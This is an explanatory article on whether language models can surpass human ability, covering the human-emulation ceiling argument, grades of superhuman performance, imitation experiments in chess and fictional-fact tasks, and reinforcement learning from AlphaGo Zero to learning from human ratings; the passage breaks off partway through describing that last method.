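# Can scaffolding or finetuning take language models past human level?

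## Why might a language model stop at human level?

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, is a neural network that takes in text and produces more text. Its behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It gets most of its knowledge by learning to predict what comes next in an enormous body of text. People wrote most of that text, so a model trained this way might end up about as able as they are, and not much abler. This supposed limit is the human-emulation ceiling. Two techniques might take a model past it. Finetuning changes the weights through further training on a particular task. Scaffolding leaves the weights alone and surrounds the model with software that prompts it, checks its output and tries again.

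### Predicting the next token

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position in a document, it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary. The training program then calculates the loss, $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.11 if the model gave that token 90% and 2.30 if it gave it 10%. The program shifts the model's weights slightly in the direction that would have lowered the loss, then moves on to more text. This stage, called pre-training, produces a base model and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. To generate text with the base model, software picks a token according to the model's probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again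 on the longer text.

A language model is trained to predict the next token a person wrote, even when what the person wrote is false. Suppose that four in five writers who complete the phrase "the capital of Switzerland is" put Bern and one in five put Zurich. A model that gives Bern a probability of 80% and Zurich 20% has an average loss of 0.50. A model that gives Bern 99% and Zurich 1% is closer to the truth, but its average loss is 0.93, because its loss is large whenever a writer put Zurich. Training therefore pushes the model towards the human mixture of right and wrong answers.

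The general statement is a standard identity. If $h$ is the distribution of human writing and $m$ the model's distribution, then

$$\text{average loss} = H(h) + D(h \,\|\, m).$$

The term $H(h)$ is the unpredictability of the writing itself, and no model can reduce it. The term $D(h \,\|\, m)$ measures the gap between the model and the writing. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. Larger networks and more data shrink this gap.

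The Swiss example slightly understates what language models can do, because real text comes with context. Geography textbooks rarely name Zurich as the capital, and a good predictor learns this too. This is why a suitable prompt can get expert answers from a base model that was also trained on a lot of nonsense. A user who always took the most likely token would get Bern every time, which is better than the average writer in the example does. So "human level" needs a more careful definition than it usually gets.

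### How much thinking fits into one forward pass

A language model produces each token in one forward pass, in which the numbers that represent the text go through the network's layers once, in order, and come out as probabilities for the next token. The number of layers is fixed, so a longer text gives each layer more to process in parallel but doesn't add steps to the pass that build on earlier steps.

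Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher whose argument for the ceiling appears below, compares what a model can do in one forward pass with the way people do arithmetic. Most of us know that three times seven is 21 without calculating, but we need a procedure for long division. A forward pass can use many stored facts and quick heuristics, but it can carry out very little of a procedure like long division. A base model asked for the remainder when a 352-digit number is divided by a 219-digit one, with no working shown, will almost certainly get it wrong.

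A model can get around this by writing down its working. Each token it writes becomes input to the next pass, so a long written calculation, known as a chain of thought, supplies the missing steps. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on small transformers, the network design behind most leading models. One task was to find the final order of five objects after a long series of rearrangements, where a guess is right one time in sixty. Models that wrote out the running result after each rearrangement solved every length tried, up to 128. Models that had to answer directly succeeded only when the series was short enough for their number of layers, and were guessing on longer ones. In the same paper, erasing the chains of openly available reasoning models lowered their accuracy on two sets of competition-style mathematics problems by 52 to 82 percentage points. *When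 Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) recounts a 2021 result in which a model with six billion weights scored 20.6% on school mathematics problems, but only 5.2% after finetuning to answer without intermediate steps.

The "ceiling" in the title of that first paper is a limit on computation per pass. It is separate from the level of human ability, but the two interact. Yudkowsky (2023) points out in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that much of the text on the internet took people hours or days to write, while the model has to predict each token in the limited number of steps its layers allow. A published proof also seldom includes the week of failed attempts behind it. A base model can therefore fall well short of the people it imitates, for reasons that more text of the same kind would not fix.

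### The argument for a ceiling

Cotton-Barratt set out his case in an essay of December 2023, *On the future of language models*. His target is a familiar line of thought. There is nothing special about human ability, so if AI is closing fast on human level in some domain, it will probably go on at the same speed and leave human level far behind. Game-playing programs did roughly this. But a program that learns chess or Go by playing itself, as Cunningham (2023), in *An AI Which Imitates Humans Can Beat Humans*, notes, sees directly whether it has won. Human play sets no standard for it. A base model is in a different position, and Cotton-Barratt's argument can be laid out like this:

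1. Base models have been closing quickly on human quality at many kinds of writing, from poems to explanations of physics.
2. They have these abilities because they emulate what people write.
3. More data and larger networks make the emulation closer. They do not replace human writing as the thing to be emulated.
4. Once the output is about as good as the best human writing of its kind, closer emulation brings little further gain in quality.
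5. So progress from this source should slow somewhere near peak human performance, and it is a mistake in principle to extend the line from GPT-2 through GPT-4 far into the superhuman range.

On this argument, the limit is peak rather than average human performance, because the right prompt or training text can make a model approximate knowledgeable people.

The strength of step 4 depends on what the model is approaching. Cotton-Barratt distinguishes three levels. An actual base model, $W_i$, approximates $W_{\text{Text}}$, the best model anyone could train on all existing writing with a large but finite amount of computing power (say, all the world's computers for a year). $W_{\text{Text}}$ in turn approximates $W_{\Omega}$, the true distribution from which human writing comes. The idea of a "true distribution" is vague, but he suggests picturing the writing of many worlds close to ours,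 including some slightly in the future, with the closer worlds counting for more.

$W_{\Omega}$ would have to infer who is writing, what they know and how they reason in order to predict perfectly what they will write next. Cotton-Barratt thinks it would need implicit models at least as rich as all the humans it predicts. It might also distinguish scientific theories that are plausible continuations of current work from those that are not. It would be less useful for radically new technology, since a text describing such technology is more likely to be fiction than a report from a neighbouring world. $W_{\text{Text}}$ has weaker versions of these strengths. It has too little computing power to simulate people in detail, and because it learns about the world only through text, it may have a poor grasp of subjects that only a handful of people have written about or that people have always described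 badly. Actual base models learn from less text and fit it less well. Cotton-Barratt calls them "inebriated" versions of $W_{\text{Text}}$, meaning that they are knowledgeable and fluent but prone to slips.

If $W_{\Omega}$ is in some ways cleverer than any person, it is harder to explain why progress toward it should slow down at human level. The best answer seems to be that predicting text well is different from writing well. Documents sampled from $W_{\Omega}$ would be ones that people might have written, of the quality that people produce. Anything it had learned beyond that would be in its probabilities, and a user would have to find a way to extract it. Cotton-Barratt allows that "the right coaxing" might extract some of it. On this reading, the ceiling applies to what a base model writes when simply asked for an answer, but much less clearly to everything the model has learned.

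He makes an explicit exception for abilities that belong to the training process itself, such as learning a language from examples or generalising from patterns. These abilities depend on the network and the training method and are not copied from human writing, so the familiar argument applies to them and they could exceed human level. The exception does not cover knowing the law or giving strategic advice, because a model learns those from what people have written.

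One commenter on the essay objected that the limit of predicting human text is superintelligence, which is close to Yudkowsky's view that predicting text can take more intelligence than writing it. The commenter added that the training data also contain text no human composed, such as the output of statistical programs. Cotton-Barratt replied that he was not ruling out superhuman abilities in larger base models. He expects the trend to break near human level, because the mechanism that had been driving improvement stops working and others, which are probably a bit slower, have to take over. This claim is weaker than the word "ceiling" suggests, so a few superhuman feats by a base model would not refute it. It would count against the claim if base models kept improving past the best people, across many domains, as fast as they had approached them.

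In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, expect superhuman ability to come from systems that learn predominantly from their own experience. They write that imitating humans, in isolation, "has not and likely cannot achieve superhuman intelligence" (quoted in *deepmind built an ai that invents*).

Developers did change course at about the point Cotton-Barratt had in mind. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, much of the progress from GPT-1 to GPT-4 came from a million-fold increase in pre-training. GPT-4.5 added another factor of ten, and OpenAI then quietly retired it. Developers shifted their effort to reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise finds that since January 2025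 gains have come increasingly from training after the base model and from extra computation at the time of use. This shift fits the prediction that other mechanisms would take over, but it is weak evidence that the quality of human writing was holding models back. Developers could have run short of fresh text, or of money for ever larger training runs, well before that happened. The change of method also doesn't show that progress slowed.

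### Finetuning and scaffolding

The remainder problem illustrates both techniques. To finetune a model for it, a developer generates a hundred thousand division problems, has the model attempt them, and adjusts the weights to make the attempts that end in the right remainder more likely. If this works, the finetuned model writes out its long division carefully without special instructions. To scaffold the same model, the developer writes a short script that prompts the model to turn the question into a line of computer code, runs the code, and returns the result, or any error message so that the model can try again. The weights don't change, but the combined system gets the remainder right.

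Some finetuning uses chosen examples, such as a large collection of radiological images or questions with answers written by paid staff, rather than a reward. Cunningham still counts training on staff-written answers as imitation, but of a narrower group, and suspects that if the staff are not experts, the model may make less use of what it learned from people who are. The ceiling argument therefore applies to this kind of finetuning much as it does to a base model. It stops applying when the training signal comes from something other than human writing, such as a program that checks the remainder.

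Scaffolding ranges from a well-chosen prompt to elaborate systems that split a job into stages, assign each stage to a separate copy of the model and keep track of the results. Cotton-Barratt likens finetuning to on-the-job training and scaffolding to good management, and expects the best systems to use both. In a thought experiment, he suggests that with enough software around it, a language model could be made to carry out the steps of any conventional AI program. This would be wildly impractical, but it shows that the model's own ability doesn't, in principle, limit what the whole system can do. However, the software in such a system would be doing nearly all the work, so the thought experiment reveals little about how far scaffolding can take language models in practice.

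### Four grades of "superhuman"

Whether a computer is better than humans depends on which human is meant, and Cunningham separates four standards. Let $a$ be the correct answer to a question, $\bar{a}$ the computer's answer and $\hat{a}_i$ the answer of person $i$ out of $n$ people, and let $E$ stand for the average over questions. The computer's error is $E[(a-\bar{a})^2]$, and each standard sets a different upper limit on this error.

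| Grade | The bar | Formula for the bar |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | error of the average person | $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i E[(a-\hat{a}_i)^2]$ |
| Medium | error of everyone's pooled answer | $E[(a-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \hat{a}_i)^2]$ |
| Strong | error of the best single person | $\min_i E[(a-\hat{a}_i)^2]$ |
| Super-strong | error of the best person on each question | $E[\min_i (a-\hat{a}_i)^2]$ |

(The formulas here tidy up the printed ones, which use two letters for the number of people and, in the last line, leave out that the smallest error means smallest in size.)

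Take an invented case. Ana, Ben and Chloe guess the heights of three towers in metres, and so does a model.

| | True height | Ana | Ben | Chloe | Pooled | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower 1 | 100 | 101 | 95 | 107 | 101 | 102 |
| Tower 2 | 60 | 64 | 61 | 49 | 58 | 58 |
| Tower 3 | 30 | 34 | 37 | 31 | 34 | 34 |
| Mean squared error | | 11 | 25 | 57 | 7 | 8 |

The weak bar is 31, the average of the three people's errors (11, 25 and 57). The medium bar is 7, the error of their averaged guesses. The strong bar is 11, the error of Ana, the best of the three. The super-strong bar uses the best guess for each tower, which is Ana's for the first, Ben's for the second and Chloe's for the third. Each of these is one metre out, so the bar is 1. The model's error is 8, so it is superhuman in the weak and strong senses but not in the medium or super-strong sense.

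A model can pass "strong" and fail "medium" because, as Cunningham points out, the two have no fixed order. Pooling works when errors point in different directions and cancel, as they do on the first two towers. If Ana had known all three heights exactly, the strong bar would have been an error of 0 while the pooled error would still have been about 6.2, so "strong" would have been the harder test. "Super-strong" is not always the hardest test either. If two people err by five metres in opposite directions, their average is exactly right even though both of them are wrong.

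Cotton-Barratt's "peak human performance" is closest to the strong grade, with the best person chosen separately for each kind of task. His argument is therefore consistent with a base model that beats the average person, or even a crowd. Cunningham thinks imitation can easily produce the first three grades, by averaging out noise and combining the knowledge of different specialists, and that only the super-strong grade is seriously in doubt. If he is right about the strong grade, the trend must break later than a simple reading of the ceiling argument implies.

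None of the four formulas includes time or money. A model that guesses exactly as Ben does, but a thousand times faster, still has Ben's error of 25. Cotton-Barratt estimated in 2023 that GPT-4's output cost about 60 cents for as much text as a person could type in an hour, perhaps 5% of the minimum wage in a rich country. He thinks human-quality work at such prices could transform an economy even if no answer were better than a person's. Speed can also improve quality indirectly. People's considered answers tend to be better than their snap judgements, and a fast, cheap model can draft, criticise and redo its answer many times. Cotton-Barratt suggests that if reflection were the only thing added, the result might be no better than what groups of people could achieve by working slowly and carefully.

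## Can a model beat the people it imitates through imitation alone?

A model trained only to imitate people can outperform every one of them, and researchers have built small models that do. How far this can go depends on the source of the advantage, and Cunningham lists five: people's answers are noisy, people specialise, a model can combine what different people know, it may generalise better than they do from the same data, and it may absorb knowledge that people use but can't state. Most of the evidence comes from models built to test this. Today's chatbots have also been trained to earn rewards, so it is hard to tell how much of their ability came from imitation.

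### Noise and temperature

People disagree about the same question, and one person may answer it differently on different days. A model that has learned the whole spread of answers can settle on the most common one. The usual control for this is temperature, a setting in the software that picks tokens. At temperature $\tau$, the software raises each probability to the power $1/\tau$ and rescales the results so that they add up to one:

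$$p_\tau(y) = \frac{p(y)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_{y'} p(y')^{1/\tau}}.$$

At temperature 1 the probabilities stay as they were. Near 0, the likeliest option takes almost everything.

Suppose that in some chess position 40% of players find the best move, and the rest split equally among four mistakes. A perfect imitator at temperature 1 also finds the best move 40% of the time. At temperature 0.25 each probability is raised to the fourth power, which gives 0.0256 for the best move and about 0.0005 for each mistake, so the model plays the best move about 93% of the time. Now suppose that in another position half of the players fall into a trap, 30% find the best move and 20% play something else.

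| | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered errors: best move | 40% | 64% | 93% |
| Scattered errors: each of four mistakes | 15% | 9% | 2% |
| Shared error: best move | 30% | 24% | 11% |
| Shared error: the trap | 50% | 66% | 87% |
| Shared error: other mistake | 20% | 11% | 2% |

A low temperature works like a vote among the people in the training data. It removes scattered errors and strengthens common ones.

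A model that averages the answers of the people it imitates does better than the average person, and if their errors differ enough, it also does better than the best single person. When the answer is something like a chess move, it can't do better than whoever answers each question best, because voting can only select a move that someone proposed. It can when the answers are numerical guesses, because overestimates and underestimates can cancel.

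### Chess models that outplayed their teachers

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when this happens and tested it on chess. They use "transcendence" for the case in which a model's average reward is higher than that of the best individual expert behind its training data:

$$R(\hat{f}) > \max_i R(f_i).$$

This is the strong grade of superhuman, except that it uses a reward instead of an error and compares the model only with the people who supplied the data.

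Zhang and colleagues' theory assumes unlimited data and experts who are all equally likely to have answered any given question. A perfect imitator then reproduces the average of the experts' probabilities, so at temperature 1 its expected reward is the average of theirs, which can't exceed the best expert's. At low enough temperatures, the model beats the best expert exactly when always choosing its most likely option would. They prove that this condition holds for a single expert who is right apart from random mistakes, and for a group in which each expert is perfect in one area and guesses at random elsewhere.

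A small example shows why the second case works. One player always finds the best move in openings and picks at random among ten moves in endgames, while another does the reverse. If positions are divided equally between the two kinds, each player finds the best move 55% of the time. A model that imitates the average of the two players gives the best move a 55% probability in every position and each of the other nine moves 5%. At temperature 1 the model does as well as each player, and near temperature 0 it always finds the best move.

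Zhang and colleagues trained three transformers, each with 50 million weights, on chess games from the website Lichess. The first was trained only on games by players with ratings up to 1000, the second up to 1300 and the third up to 1500. The training text listed each game's moves followed by the result, and didn't include the board, the rules or the players' ratings. Each model then played 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish, and lost a game if it failed to produce a legal move in five tries.

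At a temperature of 0.001, the 1000 and 1300 models both reached a rating of around 1500. Most of the gain came from a few positions. For the 1000 model, the low temperature raised Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning by only about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. We would expect this if the vote mainly prevents occasional blunders. In a post on the same work, Zhang and Malach (2024) give the earlier example of Maia 1, a different kind of network that learned from players rated 1100 to 1200 and plays at about 1500.

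The 1500 model did not pass its cap. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its training games were not varied enough. They suggest that a player rated 1000 may be roughly a 1500 player who makes random mistakes, but that more than random mistakes separates a 1500 player from a 2000 player. They found that in positions that occurred often, players' choices varied less in the games with higher caps. However, this measure leaves out most of the middle of the game, where nearly every position is unique. All three models also ended up near 1500, so that may be about as well as a network of that size can play without seeing the board.

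If lack of variety is the right explanation, averaging would help least near peak human performance, where the human-emulation ceiling is supposed to be. Good players make fewer scattered mistakes for a vote to remove, and the mistakes they still make are more often ones they share. According to Zhang and Malach, an average player's rating is about 1500, so none of these models came anywhere near the best humans. Zhang and colleagues also found that lower temperatures improved several language models' answers to reading-comprehension questions, but they stress that they have shown only that this removes errors, and they have no evidence of novel solutions beyond those of a human expert.

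### Learning from specialists

*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to people who know different things. The researchers built a network of facts about fictional people and places, had simulated experts write paragraphs about it, and finetuned language models to imitate the paragraphs. In the first test, 100 experts each knew a random 20% of the facts and were wrong about the rest. About 20 experts therefore agreed on each correct answer, while the other 80 gave various wrong answers. A model trained on their writing got over 80% right at temperature 0, but close to 20% at temperature 1.

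Real people's errors are rarely this independent, since many non-experts believe the same wrong thing. Specialisation can help even then, provided that people write mostly about what they know. Cunningham's examples are that a language model will answer a question about bugs like an entomologist and one about water like a hydrologist. For two experts $a$ and $b$, Abreu and colleagues show that transcendence requires

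$$E\big[(r_a - r_b)(g_a - g_b)\big] > 0,$$

where $r$ is how well an expert would answer a question and $g$ is the probability that a text on that question comes from that expert. In words, the expert who is better on a question should also be the likelier one to have written about it. Nothing in this condition calls for a low temperature. In the matching experiment, each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts and wrote mainly about those. With enough experts the model's accuracy was almost perfect, and it fell when experts wrote more about things they didn't know.

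The same mechanism makes a model worse on subjects where most of the writers are misinformed. When Cunningham asked GPT-4 about the characteristics of Virgos in 2023, it listed them as if they were facts, presumably because astrologers write most of the text about star signs. He conjectures that if everybody wrote about everything, the model would learn the average of their beliefs and do worse than each person in that person's own field. The model also misses knowledge that people never write down.

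Specialisation easily produces a model that beats any single person across many subjects. On each question, though, the model can at most match the best specialist. According to Cunningham, a model needs one of the other three mechanisms to beat that specialist.

### Combining what different people know

One case in Cunningham's formal model can be restated as a farming problem. One farmer knows that a field yields 14 tonnes with water and fertiliser, and 8 with fertiliser alone. Another knows that it yields 14 with both, and 12 with water alone. Neither farmer has seen a field that gets no water or fertiliser. A model that learned from both farmers can work out that water adds 6 tonnes and fertiliser adds 2. Assuming the two effects simply add together, it can infer that a field with neither yields $14 - 6 - 2 = 6$ tonnes. Cunningham calls this interpolation.

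Abreu and colleagues ran a similar test with questions that take two facts to answer, such as where a company's founder was born. In the hardest version, no expert knew both facts. A language model with one billion weights answered 34% of these questions correctly, against 20% for a simple statistical shortcut. Varying the wording of the training text raised this to 37%. When the model wrote down the intermediate fact first, it got more than 60% right. Abreu and colleagues point out that written reasoning changes the problem into one of specialisation, because each step then needs only a fact that some expert knows. In their preliminary tests, a larger model helped little.

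No single expert could answer any of these questions, so every right answer counts as super-strong. This is a modest achievement, because two of the experts could have found the answer by talking for a minute. But it shows that a pure imitator can answer a question that none of its teachers could. The same ability could be very useful if the relevant facts are scattered among thousands of specialists who never meet.

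There is less evidence from full-sized language models. Cunningham says he couldn't find a clear example of a question that a language model reliably answers and no human can. His best candidate comes from GPT-3, which handled Catalan fairly well after training on only 35 million words of it, 0.02% of its training text. It must have answered some questions in Catalan using knowledge that its training text contained only in other languages. He infers that no Catalan speaker knew some of those answers, which seems too strong, because Catalan speakers also read other languages.

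### Better priors and tacit knowledge

A prior is what a learner assumes before seeing the data, for example that a curve is smooth or that it repeats. Learners with different priors can draw different conclusions from the same data. Cunningham mentions research going back to the 1950s in which simple linear regression beat experts at clinical judgements based on a few cues. Perhaps a language model's priors are sometimes better than ours too.

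*How could an AI trained only on human data surpass humans?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, illustrates this with the astronomer Tycho Brahe, who recorded the positions of Mars in the late 1500s without finding the law behind them. A model predicting the next entry in Brahe's journal has a smaller loss if it can work out where Mars will be. Training therefore favours a model that captures the planet's motion, even though Brahe didn't understand it. A user would have to prompt the model carefully to benefit from this ability. Cunningham suggests that a direct question about where Venus will be on 16 June would get the answer a person would give, while an unfinished log entry, "On June the 16th Venus was observed to be", might get the model's better prediction.

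So far this is mostly hypothetical. According to the notes to the Brahe example, language models trained on orbits have failed to apply Newton's mechanics. A model can learn to continue a table of positions quite well without finding the law that generates it, and its predictions may then fail on a new kind of orbit. Cunningham knew of no clear case in which a language model had beaten people because of its priors.

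Tacit knowledge is easier to exploit. Many people can tell which of two slogans is more persuasive, but few can write a great slogan or explain what makes one work. A model that has learned to predict such judgements could score a million candidates and keep the best, which might be better than any slogan a person would have written. Cunningham thinks image generators already do something like this. In 2023 image models were about as good as average people at recognising what is in a picture, and far better at making pictures.

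This method could reach the super-strong grade, but it hardly counts as imitation alone. Imitating people's judgements only makes a model a good judge of slogans. The improvement over human writers comes from searching for slogans that score highly, or from training the model to write slogans that get high ratings.

### Is predicting text harder than writing it?

Yudkowsky argues more generally in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that predicting text can be harder than writing it. The internet probably contains a list in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the primes themselves. Writing the line "8633, 89, 97" takes one multiplication, but predicting the rest of it from "8633" requires factorisation, which is impractical for very large numbers. Another example is a hash function, which turns a text into a short code that is easy to calculate and extremely hard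 to reverse. Anyone can write a list of hashes followed by the original texts, but predicting a text from its hash would mean breaking the function. The results section of a scientific paper is a less extreme example, because the researchers recorded what happened in the laboratory, while the model has to predict it.

Yudkowsky draws the same distinction for mistakes, which a person simply makes but a model imitating that person has to predict. He compares the model to an actress who knows someone well enough to play them, errors included. She can reproduce every error without being as error-prone as the person she plays.

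A cleverer model could always achieve a lower loss, so the argument succeeds against anyone who thinks the training task offers no further challenge beyond human level. Several critics accept this but deny that it shows much about actual models.

A network of limited size learns whatever reduces its loss most easily, and factorising large numbers isn't easy. A critic of the essay imagined a game of rock-paper-scissors in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, but a program that wins a third of its games hasn't shown that it can do that. In later reviews on the essay's page, one commenter added that being human is also a task without an upper limit, since a cleverer person does better at it. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (2026) makes the related point that people are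 predictors too, since they predict what they will sense next. So it is hard to conclude much from the claim that the model's task is harder.

Another reply concerns how a model predicts text. It might understand the subject better than the writer does and use that understanding to work out what the writer will say. Or it might have learned to copy the writer's steps, so that its answers are good for the same reasons the writer's are. Copying seems likely to explain much of what today's models can do, and it gives a model no obvious way to surpass the people it copies.

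Even a model that knows more than the people it imitates will write as they would unless it is asked for something else. If a text looks like the work of a careless student, a good predictor continues it with careless mistakes. A prompt can change what kind of writer the model imitates. One suggestion is to train on chess records that give the result before the moves, and then ask for a game that White has won. This should lead the model to choose better moves for White, but it would still be imitating human winners. Further training can also change what the model writes by default.

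### People against models at guessing the next token

Base models are directly trained only to predict the next token, and people are bad at this task. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022), 60 people read passages from the web and guessed each next token. They were right in 29% of their 18,530 guesses, while GPT-3 was right 56% of the time. Even a model with only 125 million weights beat every participant. Practice barely helped. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%.

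Tokens are often fragments of words, which people find awkward to predict. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole words, the gap shrank considerably. In a second experiment, people chose between two candidate tokens and stated how confident they were. They again did worse than the smallest version of GPT-2, though partly because people are poor at putting numbers on their confidence. Combining people's guesses doesn't seem to close the gap either. Shlegeris and colleagues cite a study of a podcast transcript in which the combined guesses of 50 people were right 28% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-2.

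A model can be superhuman at predicting text and still write much worse than people do, as GPT-2 did. A writer needs only one good continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones and spend effort on details that don't matter to a reader. This is evidence for Yudkowsky's claim that the two tasks differ, and also for the reply that being good at one doesn't necessarily make a model good at the other.

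More recent work suggests that the advantage comes from memory. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) reviews studies that compare models' predictions with how long people spend on each word as they read. Until about 2022, models that predicted text better also matched human reading times better. Since then the relationship has reversed, because newer models predict words better than readers do. Oh and Linzen attribute this to the models' stronger memory, both of their training data and of the passage at hand. An English-speaking child hears or reads at most 100 million words by the age of 12, whereas Llama 3 was trained on up to 15 trillion. That training lets a model predict facts many readers don't know, such as that Elvis Presley was born in Tupelo. A model can also use the exact words of a passage thousands of words earlier.

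People's guesses also favour common words, according to earlier research cited in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* (2026). In *Clozing the Gap*, Nair and Oh (2026) find that models' probabilities predict reading effort better than people's guesses do, partly because the models are more accurate for rare words. The difference is also partly due to measurement, because a survey of a few dozen people can't distinguish a slightly unlikely word from a very unlikely one. All this looks like the benefit of having read and remembered more than anyone else, which is close to Cunningham's specialisation. It is much weaker evidence that models draw better conclusions than people from the same facts.

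### Can an imitator go beyond what people showed it?

The standard view in research on imitation learning is that a model can't surpass its expert through imitation alone. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that an imitator copies its expert's mistakes too, and that without a reward or other correcting signal "there is no mechanism to improve beyond the expert's limitations".

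In some cases, a model can't beat the people it imitates through imitation alone. In Cunningham's model, if one person writes down everything they have observed and the computer starts from the same priors, it ends up with exactly that person's answers. Over a long task, an imitator can even do worse than its teachers. Each mistake takes it further from the situations they demonstrated, so it has fewer relevant examples to follow and is more likely to make another mistake.

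A model can beat the people it imitates through imitation alone. The chess models outplayed everyone who had taught them, with no correcting signal. An imitator can therefore reach the weak, medium and strong grades, although on current evidence the strong grade is easiest to reach when the teachers are mediocre or know different things. The super-strong grade seems almost out of reach. Averaging and specialisation can't produce an answer that no demonstrator would have given, except by averaging numbers. In the only experiment here that goes further, the model combined two facts that people had already written down. Abreu and colleagues say that their framework doesn't cover "skill discovery", in which a model would find a method that none of its teachers had.

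Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, makes a stronger version of the objection in *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026). He thinks imitation can capture what people know at a given time but not how they go on learning. Someone who works on an unfamiliar problem for months develops new ideas and skills, whereas a base model's weights stay the same however long anyone uses it.

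In a thought experiment from the same debate, AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, is stopped at a rating of 2500, about grandmaster level. A transformer is then trained on the full record of how AlphaZero improved up to that point. Could the transformer, with its weights now fixed, continue the improvement to 3500? Byrnes's side says no. The other side answers that a good enough imitator could learn to carry out the learning process itself, writing out positions, evaluating them and revising its estimates. Byrnes allows that someone might build a system that keeps updating a language model's weights as it works, but he thinks the new ability would then come from the updating procedure, and imitation would only have supplied the starting point.

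## What does training for success add to imitation?

Imitation raises the probability of what people wrote. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of whatever scores well, including answers that nobody has ever written. If $h$ is the distribution of human writing, $m$ the model's distribution and $R(y)$ the score of an answer $y$, the two kinds of training maximise different averages:

$$\text{imitation: } E_{y\sim h}[\log m(y)] \qquad\qquad \text{reinforcement: } E_{y\sim m}[R(y)].$$

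The first average runs over people's texts and the second over the model's own.

In the chess position from the last section, half of the players fall into a trap, 30% find the best move and 20% play something else. If the best move wins 70% of games, the trap 20% and the other move 40%, a perfect imitator wins 39% of its games from this position. At a temperature of 0.25, it wins only about 26%. With reinforcement learning, the model plays the position many times, and moves that win more often than average become more likely. It ends up playing the best move almost every time and winning about 70% of its games, whereas imitation training would push it back towards the trap.

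The adjustments to the weights are more alike than this suggests. For a single answer, both methods shift the weights in the direction that makes the answer more likely, which is $\nabla \log m(y)$. In reinforcement learning, the model supplies the answer and the score determines the size of the shift:

$$\nabla E_{y\sim m}[R(y)] = E_{y\sim m}\big[R(y)\,\nabla \log m(y)\big].$$

A model trained for success in effect imitates its own answers in proportion to how well they did, so it can't learn from an answer it never tries.

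### Go without human games

DeepMind's programs for the board game Go provide an unusually direct comparison of the two objectives. Earlier versions of AlphaGo first learned to imitate people from 100,000 games by top amateurs, then improved by playing themselves (Quanta Magazine, 2017). One of these versions, AlphaGo Lee, beat the champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. AlphaGo Zero used no human games and started from random play (DeepMind, 2017).

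Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe how it learned. For each position, a neural network gives a probability for every move, $p$, and an estimate of who will win, $v$. A search program uses these to explore 1,600 possible continuations, which produces a better set of move probabilities, $\pi$. AlphaGo Zero plays a whole game against itself this way, and the rules determine the winner, $z$. Training then reduces

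$$(z-v)^2 - \pi^{\mathsf T}\log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term makes the network better at predicting the winner, and the last keeps its weights, $\theta$, small. The middle term is the same kind of loss used to train a language model, except that the network learns to predict the choices of its own search instead of a person's next move. As the network improves, the search it learns from improves too.

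AlphaGo Zero overtook AlphaGo Lee after 36 hours of training. After 72 hours and 4.9 million games against itself, it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0. It rediscovered many standard corner sequences and later favored variations that professionals hadn't known.

In a side experiment, Silver and colleagues trained a second network with AlphaGo Zero's design to predict the moves of human experts. This network predicted professionals' moves better than AlphaGo Zero did, but AlphaGo Zero was beating it within the first 24 hours of training.

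AlphaGo Master, an earlier program, became superhuman even though it started from human games. It used the same algorithm as AlphaGo Zero, with some hand-made features added, and beat the strongest professionals 60–0 online. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, then beat Master by 89 games to 11, so starting from human games may have made Master weaker than it could have been.

A language model can't realistically be trained for success from scratch. Every game of Go has a winner, so even random play produces something to learn from. But a network with random weights that picks among 100,000 tokens would produce a particular twenty-token answer about once in $10^{100}$ attempts, so it would practically never receive a reward. Pre-training on human text solves this problem, but it also means the model starts by trying the kinds of things people would write.

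Go has two other advantages. In self-play, the opponent improves along with the learner, while a fixed set of problems eventually becomes too easy. The rules of Go also determine who won, whereas most writing comes with no score.

### Learning from human ratings

One way to get a score is to ask people. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, did this at OpenAI for summaries of posts on the discussion site Reddit. They point out that imitation treats a made-up fact as no worse than an unusual choice of synonym, and that it teaches a model to copy the bad summaries in its data along with the good ones. Their alternative had three steps, which they could repeat:

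1. People compared pairs of summaries of the same post and chose the better one.
2. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict these choices. It gives each summary a score $r$, and its loss is $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{better}} - r_{\text{worse}})$, where $\sigma$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. If two summaries score 2 and 1, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first is 73%.
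3. Reinforcement learning trained the summarising model to get high scores, minus a penalty for moving too far from the model that had only learned by imitation.

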